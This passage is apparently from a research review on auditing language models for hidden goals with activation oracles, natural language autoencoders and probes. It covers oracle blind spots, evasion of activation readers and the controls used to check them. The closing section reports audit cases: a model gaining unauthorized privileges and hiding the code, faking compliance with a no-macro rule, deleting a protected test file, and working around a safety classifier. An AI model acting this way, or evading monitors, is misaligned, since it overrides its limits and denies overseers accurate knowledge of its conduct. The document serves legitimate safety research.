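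These probes are weaker evidence than they look. They may have learned to tell the fine-tuned models apart, a problem Bersia and Gaintseva warn about with the probes on the Taboo models. They also average over the tokens of the oracle's answer, so if an oracle always answers "tree" for a leaf model, a probe can learn that "tree" means "leaf". The probes' accuracy at an early layer suggests that something like this happened. On hints, they were already about 98% accurate at layer 4, but the paper's appendix says the activations enter the oracle at layer 18. If the appendix is right, layer 4 could only have contained information from words the oracle had already written.

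The ablations are more convincing. Bersia and Gaintseva switched off the adapter in six layers at a time and measured the probability that each same-word oracle gave to the right word. Switching it off in layers 18 to 23 raised this probability for all five words, by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The average rose from about 0.23 to 0.47, compared with 0.67 for the base oracle on hint prompts. The same-word oracles could not have given the right words such high probabilities if the information had never reached them.

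The experiment used only 20 replies per word and tested each oracle only on its own word. Switching off those layers might also improve the oracle's reading of other words, which would mean the ablation repaired more general damage from the oracle's training. Switching off the first six layers reduced the probability to almost zero, so the adapter as a whole is still necessary.

An auditor would get no warning of the leaf oracle's blind spot from its confidence. On hints from a leaf model, the leaf oracle gave its top answer an average probability of 0.86 and "leaf" only 0.28. The base oracle gave its top answer 0.80 and "leaf" 0.63. The leaf oracle was slightly more confident than the base oracle, although it was wrong much more often.

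### Italian food and submarines

In August 2026, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues reported a similar effect with quirks that involve no secrecy. Their models came from a larger collection that Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues built in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). That collection is based on small models, mainly OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. One family of models favors Italian dishes when the conversation turns to food, and another brings up submarines when the topic is the military.

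Each family has seven variants. Six come from fine-tuning the finished model on example conversations, on documents that describe the quirk, or on pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated data. Szablewski and colleagues made the seventh by adding the quirk to the data for OLMo's original preference training, when the model learns to favour some answers over others. They adjusted the training so all the variants in a family would show the quirk about equally often. The quirk appeared in only 0.14% of answers on average outside its usual context.

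Fornasiere and colleagues trained one oracle on an Italian-food model, one on a submarine model and one on an OLMo checkpoint with neither quirk. All three read activations from prompts unrelated to food or the military. A language model that wasn't told about the quirk guessed from each oracle's descriptions what fine-tuning had changed, and another model graded the guess.

The Italian-food oracle was worse than the other two at detecting the preference for Italian food, whichever of the seven methods had produced that preference. The submarine oracle detected it about as well as the clean oracle did. With the submarine models, the submarine oracle did worse than the other two, and the Italian-food oracle did about as well as the clean one. So training an oracle on a quirky model made it worse at detecting that model's quirk, but not worse in general.

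They found this both with raw activations and with differences, computed by subtracting the activations of the model that the oracle came from. The raw activations are the better test. If both models like Italian food, subtraction removes some of what they share, so even a perfect oracle would have less to find. Fornasiere and colleagues expected some signal to remain in the differences because the variants seem to represent the quirk differently.

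They also repeated the Taboo experiment on Gemma 2 9B, with a separate oracle for each secret word. Each oracle did much worse than the base oracle on the model it came from, both when prompts demanded the word and when they asked for hints. The oracles also tended to do somewhat worse than the base oracle on models with other words. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that this is because all Taboo models share secret-keeping behavior. No oracle recovered any of the words on unrelated prompts, which agrees with the zeros in Bersia and Gaintseva's results.

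### Why training would teach an oracle to ignore a quirk

Fornasiere and colleagues offer an explanation, which they describe as an intuition and not a precise theory. Suppose that the activation for a prompt $x$ is roughly a sum of three parts:

$$h(x) = \mu + d(x) + q(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average activation, which is the same for every prompt. The term $d(x)$ reflects what the prompt is about, and $q(x)$ is the quirk, in this case Italian food. The quirk term is larger when the prompt is about food, but the assumption is that some of it is present in everything the model processes.

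The oracle's training questions are about the text, and the right answers come from the text or from existing labels. These answers would be the same if a different model had supplied the activations, so they depend on $d(x)$ and never on $\mu$ or $q(x)$. If the oracle mentions Italian food because of $q(x)$, its answer is wrong and its loss rises, so training removes the tendency.

Suppose, for example, that one entry of the activation measures how strongly the model represents Italian food. In a clean model, it is 0 for most text and 6 for text about pasta. The quirk adds 4 to this entry on all text, so the values become 4 and 10. An oracle trained on the clean model can tell the two kinds of text apart by mentioning Italian food whenever the entry is above 3. An oracle trained on the quirky model needs a higher cutoff, such as 7.

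Now the quirky model processes a question about train times, and the entry is 4. The oracle from the clean model mentions Italian food, which gives the auditor a clue because the question is about trains. The oracle from the quirky model reports nothing unusual. Both oracles answer all their training questions correctly, so nobody could tell them apart by their training scores.

### How well the explanation fits

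The example implies that a quirk-trained oracle should still name the quirk when the model represents it much more strongly than usual. The Taboo results roughly fit this. A leaf model presumably represents the word more strongly than usual when it composes a hint about leaves. The same-word oracles still named the word on 35% of hints, compared with less than 1% of the time when the reply was "I understand".

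The explanation also predicts a larger blind spot when the secret is present in the model's activations on ordinary text, because the oracle trains on such text. Bersia and Gaintseva provide data that can test this, although they don't use it that way. They averaged the difference between each Taboo model's activations and the original model's on unrelated questions, then used the logit lens to see how highly the secret word ranked among about 152,000 tokens. For the cooperative models trained only on Taboo data, "moon" ranked 352nd, "wave" 716th, "leaf" 734th and "flag" 3,770th. No word ranked in the top 20,000 for the cooperative models trained partly on chat, and only "flag" did for the strict models trained only on Taboo data. The blind spot was large in the cooperative models trained only on Taboo data and small in the other two groups.

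"Book" doesn't fit the pattern. It ranked about 47,000th in the group with the large blind spot, but the same-word oracle still scored only 45% on hints for "book", compared with 78% for the other-word oracles. The logit lens ranked "book" lower than the other words even on hints, so the lens may just be a poor detector for this word.

A more serious difficulty is that the base oracle never named a secret word from an unrelated question. In the train-times example, the clean oracle detects the quirk because it is present everywhere. With the Taboo models, the constant part would have to be too faint for a clean oracle to name but strong enough for another oracle to learn to ignore. This is possible, since the ranks above come from averaging 200 activations and an oracle trains on about a million examples, but nobody has shown that it happens. The explanation fits the Italian-food and submarine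 models better, because clean oracles could detect those quirks from unrelated prompts.

The Taboo results also have a rival explanation. A Taboo model has learned never to say its word, and an oracle built from it might have inherited this habit. Bersia and Gaintseva describe the effect in much this way in a post about their work. But it is unclear whether the oracles were built from the Taboo models. The main text of their paper describes them as adapted copies of those models, while the appendix describes them as adapters on the original Qwen3-8B, which had no such habit to pass on.

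Inherited secrecy can't explain the results for Italian food in any case. Those models don't tend to avoid the subject, and an oracle that inherited their preference should mention Italian food more often, not less. Both mechanisms could have contributed to the Taboo results on Gemma 2 9B, where Fornasiere and colleagues did build each oracle on the secret-keeping model.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tested a related tool on a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a single adapter that makes fine-tuned versions of the model describe their own behaviour. Unlike an oracle, the adapter doesn't receive another model's activations, but it too learns from a set of correct answers. They studied two AuditBench behaviours, flattering Anthropic researchers and hard-coding answers to coding tests. When fine-tuning added the behaviour after the adapter's training,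 the model with the adapter described it in 22% and 26% of answers, respectively. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the behaviour had been in the model throughout the adapter's training and no training answer mentioned it.

The drop fits Fornasiere and colleagues' explanation, and it occurred in a model about 70 times the size of OLMo-2-1B. However, the rates did not fall to zero. Both behaviours depend on the situation, so they may have been inactive during much of the adapter's training. Alternatively, the adapter may have learned to describe behaviour in general. Shenoy and colleagues also warn that on a base model the adapter often reports behaviours that the model doesn't have. An auditor who didn't know the right answer would have to pick it out from among these false reports.

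### When there is no clean base model

In these experiments, the auditor's remedy is to use an oracle trained on a version of the model from before it acquired the secret. The researchers have that version because they planted the secret themselves, but for a real model it may not exist. A goal might arise during pretraining or develop gradually over several later stages. Even if it first appeared at a specific point in training, the auditor would have to know about the goal to find that point.

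Karvonen and colleagues trained each of their oracles on a model that had already been pretrained and instruction-trained. Such a model is certain to lack only what researchers add afterwards. If it already has an unwanted goal, the oracle trains with that goal present, and its blind spot for the goal carries over to every audit of a later version. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that reusing an oracle on later versions is a large part of why oracles take little compute. They recommend that researchers also report how an oracle performs on the exact model it was trained on.

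Unlike in evasion, the audited model has not changed. An auditor with a base oracle could still read its secret. But an auditor who has only the oracle with the blind spot gets the same clean report as with a model that has learned to evade. The auditor also can't detect the problem from a drop in the oracle's score, because this oracle could never read the secret well.

If the explanation is right, the risk depends on how often a goal is active. An aim that affects everything a model does, such as pleasing whoever is rating it, would be active throughout the oracle's training. A plan that becomes active only when the model has access to certain files would almost never be active while the model processes the web pages and chat logs that oracles train on. The oracle would have little opportunity to learn to ignore that plan, but an auditor could read it only by finding a situation that activates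 it.

A natural language autoencoder might have a similar weakness. Its reconstructor can learn a model's average activation and add it every time, so describing content that never changes doesn't improve the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an autoencoder from a model with a drive to exploit reward models. The autoencoder still found the drive, but the drive was probably more active in some passages than in others. Bersia and Gaintseva note that nobody knows whether their effect extends to autoencoders.

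One possible remedy is to train the oracle on an early checkpoint, saved before the goal is likely to have formed. But the earlier the checkpoint, the more it differs from the model being audited, and the less reason there is to expect the oracle to work on that model. Fornasiere and colleagues list this as a question for future work.

Another is to make a substitute for the missing model. In Manifund's *Surrogate base model for mechanistic interpretability*, a request for research funding, Fornasiere proposes training a suspect model to lose a broad range of behaviours and using the result as the clean reference. If this training removes too much, the two models will differ by many lost abilities, and the goal will be hard to spot among them. If it removes too little, a goal that appears only in rare situations may survive in the supposedly clean model. The first experiments would also target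 a known quirk, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal can't do.

Bersia and Gaintseva suggest mixing activations from many models into the oracle's training, but have not tested this. If Fornasiere and colleagues' explanation is right, variety alone might not be enough. The oracle would also need training questions whose right answers depend on what is unusual about each model, like those used to train the introspection adapter.

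### What small models and planted quirks leave open

The evidence for the blind spot in oracles comes from models with one to nine billion parameters. Bersia and Gaintseva used five common nouns and one original model, and the large effect appeared in only one of their four groups of Taboo models. Fornasiere and colleagues describe their set-up as a worst case, because their oracles came from models that already expressed the quirk fully. An oracle trained halfway through a goal's development might have a partial blind spot or none.

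How a model acquires a quirk also matters, even when a clean base model is available for comparison. With that comparison, Szablewski and colleagues' oracles led to a correct identification of the quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8% of the time on average for models that had learned the quirk during ordinary preference training. The altered or added examples made up less than 2.5% of the data at that stage, which is closer to how a real model might pick up an unwanted habit. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from still earlier stages to be harder to detect, but haven't tested this.

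The training method does not affect every reader in the same way. *How to train your model organism* (2026) applied the logit lens to the raw activations of 19 of these models. At least 88% of the time, a randomly chosen model trained on pairs of answers was more readable than a randomly chosen one trained by supervised fine-tuning. With so few models, this is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that a blind spot for one kind of planted quirk will be the same size for another.

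Testing a trait that nobody planted is harder, because the oracle may share the audited model's knowledge as well as its traits. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes an attempt to do this using facts that Qwen models censor. The oracle came from Qwen and already had these facts in its weights, so a correct answer didn't show that it had read them from the activations. It answered more readily when it received no activations.

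## Testing whether a silent oracle means an absent goal

An oracle may report no hidden goal because the model has none, because the model evades the oracle, or because the oracle has a blind spot. An auditor needs two kinds of evidence to distinguish these cases. If the model still behaves as though it has the goal, the goal is probably still there. If the oracle finds similar goals that researchers have planted, its silence is less likely to be its own error. Researchers have learned a good deal about these errors, but mostly from models that nobody had trained to evade anything.

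### Vague answers and invented ones

Activation oracles answer almost any question, so a "silent" oracle is usually one whose answers don't mention a goal. Those answers can be empty or wrong. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda took 77 readings of Qwen3-32B as it reasoned about problems in mathematics, physics and logic. A judging model classed 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic. A typical one was that Qwen3-32B was uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any mathematics problem. Other answers were specific but invented. For example, while Qwen3-32B worked out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, the oracle reported that it was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

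An oracle asked what a scheming model is planning might answer that the model is considering how to help the user. This answer seems to clear the model, even though the oracle has extracted almost nothing from its activations. An auditor can check whether the same reading correctly describes other specific things that can't be inferred from the nearby text. If it does, the oracle's failure to mention a goal is stronger evidence that the goal is absent.

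Requiring an oracle's repeated samples to agree filters out some invented answers, which makes a positive report more trustworthy but silence less informative. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the Taboo word ten times and accepted an answer only if at least 80% of the samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items passed the filter. All of these models had a secret word, so an auditor who took disagreement to mean there was no secret would have been wrong about four times in five.

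Sampling also can't remove an error that the oracle makes every time. Jakkli and colleagues gave the model arithmetic problems and asked the oracle which number the model was about to write. The oracle mostly answered 10 or 12, even when the right answer was 138 or −8369, so ten samples might well have agreed on a wrong number.

### The same words in a different context

Text inversion is the most dangerous error for an audit of hidden goals, because an oracle that relies on it can score well on many tests but misses a goal that does not appear in the text.

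Researchers can expose text inversion by keeping the text the same and changing what the model knows. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one that lacked necessary information, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They picked 54 neutral fragments of the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

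| Problem the model received | Fragment the oracle read | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete case | 57% |

The gap in the first two rows disappears when the fragments are identical, so those rows alone don't show that the oracle can detect the model's confusion. With identical fragments, the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and correctly named the missing fact at most once.

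The model might not represent its lack of information at every neutral fragment, so in some cases the oracle may have had nothing to read. A probe on the same activations can help settle this. Jakkli and colleagues used one in a test of flattery, choosing prompts where a hint about the user's preference flips the model's answer but the model never mentions the hint in its written reasoning. The oracle's AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.60, and the probe's was 0.77. The probe's score is probably too high because they tested it on its own training examples. The test also included only 20 prompts.

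Bauer and colleagues attribute the oracle's poor result largely to its tendency to answer "No". This can't be the whole explanation if Jakkli and colleagues computed the AUROC from the oracle's scores, because an AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold separating "yes" from "no". The two teams also used different models.

Jakkli and colleagues next looked at 2,300 points where a model changed course in its reasoning. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason about 10% of the time. This fell to about 5% after they removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. In 15 cases, they edited the earlier reasoning and left the tokens at the reading point unchanged. The oracle's answer followed the edit in eight cases, but each time it only repeated a word from just before the reading point.

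More simply, an auditor can put the same question to an ordinary model that has only the text, or run the oracle without activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends that future evaluations include, as standard, the run without activations and tasks that text inversion can't solve. These checks can show that an oracle was never reading the model's state, but they can't reveal evasion, because an oracle may pass them all on an ordinary model and still fail on one whose activations have changed.

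Oracles can sometimes detect information that isn't in the text. Jakkli and colleagues added a vector for the concept of pirates to the model's activations, so weakly that its writing barely changed. The oracle mentioned the sea and a taste for adventure, while a language model given only the text detected nothing. Narrow fine-tuning may work much like adding such a vector, which could explain why oracles do better on model organisms than on these other tasks.

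*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes text inversion explicit by training one model to reconstruct the source text from an activation and having a separate, fixed model answer questions about the reconstruction. This method beat the strongest earlier one by up to 17.1 percentage points at recovering the gist of texts and up to 9.3 at recovering their details. An auditor can also read the reconstruction behind each answer. But the reconstruction is unlikely to include a goal that the source text never mentions, so the method is better suited to checking claims about a conversation than to searching for a hidden goal.

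### What AObench measures

Bauer and colleagues built a test suite, AObench, around these problems. It has eleven tasks. In one, the oracle receives activations for identical tokens from different contexts and should give different answers. Seven others ask it to:

- name a Taboo word
- detect flattery
- identify the persona a model has adopted
- predict a multiple-choice answer
- predict a number in a calculation
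- foresee a change of course
- notice missing information

The other three grade whether its descriptions are specific, free of obvious inventions and about the right subject.

Better training questions contributed most to the rise in the oracle's overall score from 0.244 to 0.435. On their own, training on text written by the audited model added about 0.03, and reading a slightly later layer added about 0.025. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to only 0.205, so the improved oracle is still often vague. It at first invented things more often, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to its making more specific claims. Its score for avoiding inventions then rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

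Other results suggest that the oracles have little advantage over simpler tools. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. In a single run, they also trained a model that received all the preceding text instead of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracles. They aren't confident enough in that run to treat it as strong evidence. If the result holds, AObench scores don't show that reading activations adds much to reading text.

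In AObench, only the Taboo task uses models trained to withhold something, and no task uses a model trained to evade an activation reader. A good AObench score is evidence that an oracle works on ordinary models. An auditor needs that evidence before interpreting a case where the oracle doesn't report a goal.

### Planted secrets and ordinary transcripts

A positive control is a case with a known secret, used to test whether the oracle can find it. A negative control is a case without the secret, used to measure how often the oracle reports it anyway. An auditor needs both, because an oracle that reports the secret in every case would pass any positive control.

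In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made controls from a model's own misconduct. They wrote 62 office tasks, such as looking up an identifier or a citation, that Qwen3-8B could not complete because some information was missing. They kept the cases in which the model reliably made up an answer without disclosing it, then searched the NLA's descriptions for signs that the model represented the answer as made up, such as a mention of mock records. The search gave false positives on about 1% of transcripts without a made-up answer.

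Researchers cannot plant a known answer for some content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, which no outsider can observe. They read 50 random tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. This method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven evaluations where the model never mentioned a test.

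In place of a positive control, they varied how likely the model was to suspect it was being tested. They added vectors to its activations to raise or lower its suspicion, and they rewrote prompts to be more realistic. The share of flagged transcripts rose with the vectors that raised suspicion and fell with those that lowered it. With more realistic prompts, the share fell or stayed the same. This is good evidence that the NLA responds to something related to the suspicion, but an auditor can't learn from it how often the NLA misses that suspicion.

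Small samples limit what controls can show. An oracle with a 6% false-alarm rate would raise no false alarms on 50 independent control transcripts about 5% of the time ($0.94^{50} \approx 0.045$). By the same calculation, an auditor who finds nothing in 50 independent readings can't rule out a goal that the oracle detects in 6% of readings.

Testing an oracle on a planted secret, as a positive control, can expose a badly trained oracle, the wrong layer, an unsuitable question or a learned blind spot for the planted content. It is weaker evidence about evasion, because ordinary fine-tuning probably puts the secret where an oracle would normally find it. An auditor might instead plant a harmless secret in a copy of the suspect model. If the model had learned a general way to make content unreadable, the oracle might miss this secret too, which would warn the auditor. If the model had learned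 to hide only one goal, the oracle would find the planted secret, and the result would be falsely reassuring. None of these studies tried this on a model trained to evade an activation reader.

Controls also help in choosing the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw swings of about 10 points from rewordings as simple as replacing "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether it had acted out of ethical concern. A wording that finds more planted secrets may simply produce more accusations, so the auditor should also try it on negative controls. The auditor should choose a set of wordings before looking at the suspect model. Donnelly and colleagues reversed the order of the options and also asked their question with and without an instruction to answer in a single word. Using several wordings protects against an oracle that misunderstands a question or favours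 one answer, but it can't help if the oracle no longer recognises the content.

### Testing one claim with the reconstructor

A natural language autoencoder has a possible built-in check on its descriptions. Deleting a claim that is true of the activation should make the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but they consider the reconstructor only a weak test of single claims because the differences were so noisy.

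The share of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details. For a text about Korean history, for example, the NLA got the subject right but cited a chronicle that the text doesn't mention.

Denamganaï's measurements help to explain why the reconstructor is so insensitive. One description made nine claims, including that a user wanted help with trademark compliance. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" makes one of these false. On average, changing a single token turned the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees. The reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation, and the turn was nearly at right angles to that error. Treating these small angles as distances on a flat surface, Pythagoras gives a new error of

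$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$$

The error therefore grows by about 0.06 degrees, which matches what Denamganaï measured for descriptions with one false claim. Lightly rewording a description while keeping every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much, so the reconstructor is far more sensitive to wording than to whether the claims are true.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested 1,517 specific claims from a publicly released NLA by replacing them with false alternatives. The reconstruction measurably depended on only about 2% of them. Dingeto treats this as a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control that added candidate topics to a description and ranked the results, the test picked out a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If a report is silent about a goal an auditor suspects, the auditor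 could add the goal to the description and see whether the reconstruction improves, but a failure to improve would be weak evidence that the goal is absent.

As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues, a description can contain enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Denamganaï cites an extreme example, in which Zhang and Turner started an NLA's training from implausible descriptions. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for one with a normal start, but a judging model found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the normal NLA.

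A second, separately trained reconstructor can expose a private code between the verbalizer and its original reconstructor. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on some false wording. It depended on 53–89% of the claims that carried such a code. With an independent reconstructor, this fell to 8–23%, while true claims stayed important. Changing the reconstructor can't reveal a goal that the verbalizer never mentions.

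Intervening on the model gives a stronger test of a claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an NLA's description, converted the old and new versions into activations, and added the difference to the audited model's activation. When they replaced every reference to a rabbit with one to a mouse, a rhyme that would have ended in "rabbit" ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, the instructions rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often. Such tests can show that a reported belief affects what the model does, but the auditor needs a report to edit.

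### Reading more layers and tokens

Bazzani and Mossing show that an activation reader can miss a secret by reading the wrong layer. Their basic NLA was trained only on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but for six Taboo words, including "snow" and "ship", it recovered the secret more reliably from activations in an early layer.

They therefore built a multilayer NLA, whose verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers at a single token. It was better than the basic version at finding these six words and did about as well or better on the other tests. An NLA like this might catch a model that keeps its goal out of one layer and uses it in another. But the reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24, and rebuilding more layers brought no clear benefit. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the verbalizer may leave out content from other layers if it doesn't help rebuild layer 24. A goal confined to the last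 few layers could then reach the verbalizer without appearing in its description.

They also gave the verbalizer a learned summary of the activations at earlier tokens, which clearly helped with only one task, dating book excerpts. The verbalizer can instead receive an average over a window of tokens, so covering a long transcript takes less compute. Whether wider windows helped depended on what they were looking for. Traces of a Taboo word are strongest at the start of the assistant's turn, so wider windows diluted them. Traces of an invented record run through the whole invented passage, so wider windows helped until they extended beyond it. An auditor who doesn't know how a goal is spread over a transcript should therefore try several widths. This can reveal a goal that is faint everywhere or strong at one token, but not one encoded in a way that is unfamiliar to the verbalizer.

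Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase of training to reduce false claims, in which a judging model rewards claims it can verify and penalises those it can disprove. Claims about the text became much more accurate, and the only clear drawback was lower sensitivity to concepts injected into the activations. When they applied such a penalty throughout training, false claims fell mainly because the descriptions became vague. The judge in the final phase checks only claims about the text and its likely continuation. Claims about the model's inner state receive no reward, so this phase does not encourage the verbalizer to report a hidden goal.

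More training doesn't reliably help either. Every score improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, the NLA's reconstructions and its ability to find Taboo words kept improving, but it got worse at dating books and at describing how the model had solved a mathematics problem. An auditor who judged the NLA by FVE alone would have chosen a version that misses more of some kinds of content. Bazzani and Mossing give three possible reasons why an NLA leaves information out. The information may be absent from the activations, it may not help reconstruction enough to earn a reward, or the NLA may not have learned to report it yet.

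The first reason may matter most for scheming. In one test, the NLA had to reveal whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which depends on what the model would have done without the hint. Neither longer training nor a better design improved the result much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would do under other conditions. They cite a later study by Karvonen and others in which predictions of how prompt edits would change behaviour were no better with NLAs or several other readers than with the transcript alone. Scheming partly concerns what a model would do if nobody were watching, so when a reader reports no hidden goal, the activations it was given may not contain the answer.

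### A new reader of another kind

A model may also represent something that it can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention backdoors, behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. A model may be unable to state its trigger even when other tools can detect it, and an NLA built from that model might have the same limitation. Dingeto measured a milder version of this gap, in which a probe could decode facts 55–72% of the time but they appeared correctly in an NLA's descriptions only 15–26% of the time. If no verbal reader can express the content, rewording a question won't recover it, but a probe might.

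The auditor should train such a probe on the suspect model's current activations, because an outdated activation reader can fail in the same way as one the model has learned to evade. In Dingeto's experiments, probes fell almost to chance after the model was trained for 1,500 more steps, even though that training did not target the probes and the information was still there. Fitting a linear conversion between the old and new activations restored the probes in all nine cases, with no labelled examples.

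A newly trained probe can expose evasion that relied on an older reader's particular mistakes. If the probe is linear, it would still miss a goal encoded only in products of activation entries, like the secret bit in the earlier example. Any supervised probe also needs labelled examples, so the auditor must already suspect a specific goal. Even then, a probe can succeed for the wrong reason, as Bersia and Gaintseva warn about telling fine-tuned models apart, so the auditor must test it on models that were not used to train it.

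Dingeto proposes training the audited model so that chosen content stays readable. Small classifiers attached to the model learn to predict this content, and their errors count towards the model's loss. In tests on a small open model with 8 or 64 chosen words, newly trained probes detected the words with an AUROC of at least 0.95, compared with 0.77–0.80 without this training. The method keeps only the content that developers choose in advance readable, and the presence of particular words is much simpler than a goal.

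### Comparing models and testing behaviour

An auditor with a clean base model can look for what has changed without asking an oracle. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) does this with the weights. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a weight matrix in the fine-tuned model and the same matrix in the base model. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts, ordered from largest to smallest:

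$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

The method keeps only the first part, on the assumption that the planted behaviour accounts for most of the change. On the 56 AuditBench models, it performed much better than earlier methods when models learned their behaviour from documents, but close to the baseline when they learned it from example conversations. A second method amplifies differences between the next-token scores of the fine-tuned model and a reference model. It performs about as well. When no base model is available, a copy with a safety prompt can serve as the reference.

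Neither method depends on how an oracle interprets an activation, so training against the oracle wouldn't necessarily defeat them. But comparing a model with its base model can't reveal a goal that the base model already had. A small change may also be hard to find among the many that ordinary post-training makes. A large change that the oracle can't explain is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the model has a hidden goal.

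Testing behaviour is the most direct way to distinguish an absent goal from one the oracle failed to read. If the behaviour associated with the goal persists, the auditor can use controls and earlier readings to judge whether the model is evading the oracle or the oracle is making an error. Behavioural tests fail when the goal doesn't affect anything the auditor observes, as with a plan that waits for a situation the tests never create. The goal's inactivity can then explain both the good behaviour and the oracle's silence.

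### Which checks have faced an evasive model

Of all these checks, measuring behaviour directly has the strongest record on models trained against a reader. Bailey and colleagues, and Wong and colleagues, used it to find that misconduct continued after probes had stopped flagging it, though both teams knew which behaviour to measure.

Newly trained readers have a mixed record of recovering hidden information. Elazar and Goldberg's new classifiers recovered part of what their adversary could no longer find, but *Neural Chameleons* reports that evasion can carry over to unseen probes. Dingeto found that information can also disappear when nobody means to hide it. After a small model was trained to bring its activations closer to a reader's reconstruction of them, even new linear probes could not recover some facts. The model still predicted text as well as before, so a test of general ability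 would have missed the loss.

Dingeto also tested the reconstruction score by optimising the text of false explanations to score well. This removed about 87% of the penalty for lying. A probe on the activations still detected the lies with an AUROC of 0.95 if the audited model had been trained to keep the content readable, but performed at chance otherwise. The test changed only the explanations, so it shows that the reconstruction score is easy to game but not how well the probe would work if the activations changed.

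The other checks include repeated sampling, several wordings, identical text in different contexts, planted secrets, multilayer NLAs, wider windows, independent reconstructors and comparisons of weights. The evidence for them comes from models that nobody had optimised against a reader. AuditBench models come closest, but their training scored only text. There is still some reason to expect these checks to help, because a model that has learned to evade one question at one layer may not evade a different question at another. Measuring how far evasion carries over between such readings would require a model that had learned to evade an oracle.

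## How much an oracle report should count in an audit for scheming

Developers already use activation readers to audit new models, although nobody has measured how well a model could learn to evade an oracle. Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. The readers in these audits are mostly verbalizers from natural language autoencoders. Anthropic first called its verbalizer an "activation oracle" but, according to the Claude Mythos Preview card, renamed it to avoid confusion with the question-answering oracles of Karvonen and colleagues. Evidence from real audits therefore applies only partly to those oracles.

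### What the readers found in Claude models

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem and a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. They then traced which internal features influenced the answer, and found that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on its own result. An auditor who only searched the descriptions for "deception" would have counted this as a finding.

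The Mythos Preview audit produced more worrying examples. In one, an early version of the model needed to edit files it didn't have permission to edit. It found a way to run code with privileges it shouldn't have had, and made that code remove itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave the innocent explanation that this would keep later file comparisons clean, but the verbalizer described the same step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". A sparse autoencoder also showed active features for manipulation and concealment. Anthropic has not observed such cover-ups in the final version.

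In one training episode, the model had instructions not to use macros. It used them anyway and defined an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`. The model wrote nothing about a grader, but the verbalizer's descriptions at these tokens called the variable a trick and mentioned cheating detection. In another episode, the model deleted a test file that it had been told not to modify. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned grading at about 10% of tokens, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer in this episode because its descriptions mentioned grading at so many tokens, though the prompt mentioned a reward, which may have influenced them. Nobody tested whether thoughts about a grader affected the model's actions in either episode.

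Different methods of reading a model's activations can also give conflicting evidence about its intent. When a safety classifier blocked a risky setting in a script, Mythos Preview planned a workaround. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer's output indicated that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong, and an audit for scheming depends on telling the two apart.

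In all of these cases, the transcript already showed the conduct. The readers helped researchers interpret it and, in some other cases, find such conduct among many transcripts. That is useful, but it is not the same as discovering a goal that the model's behaviour had not revealed.

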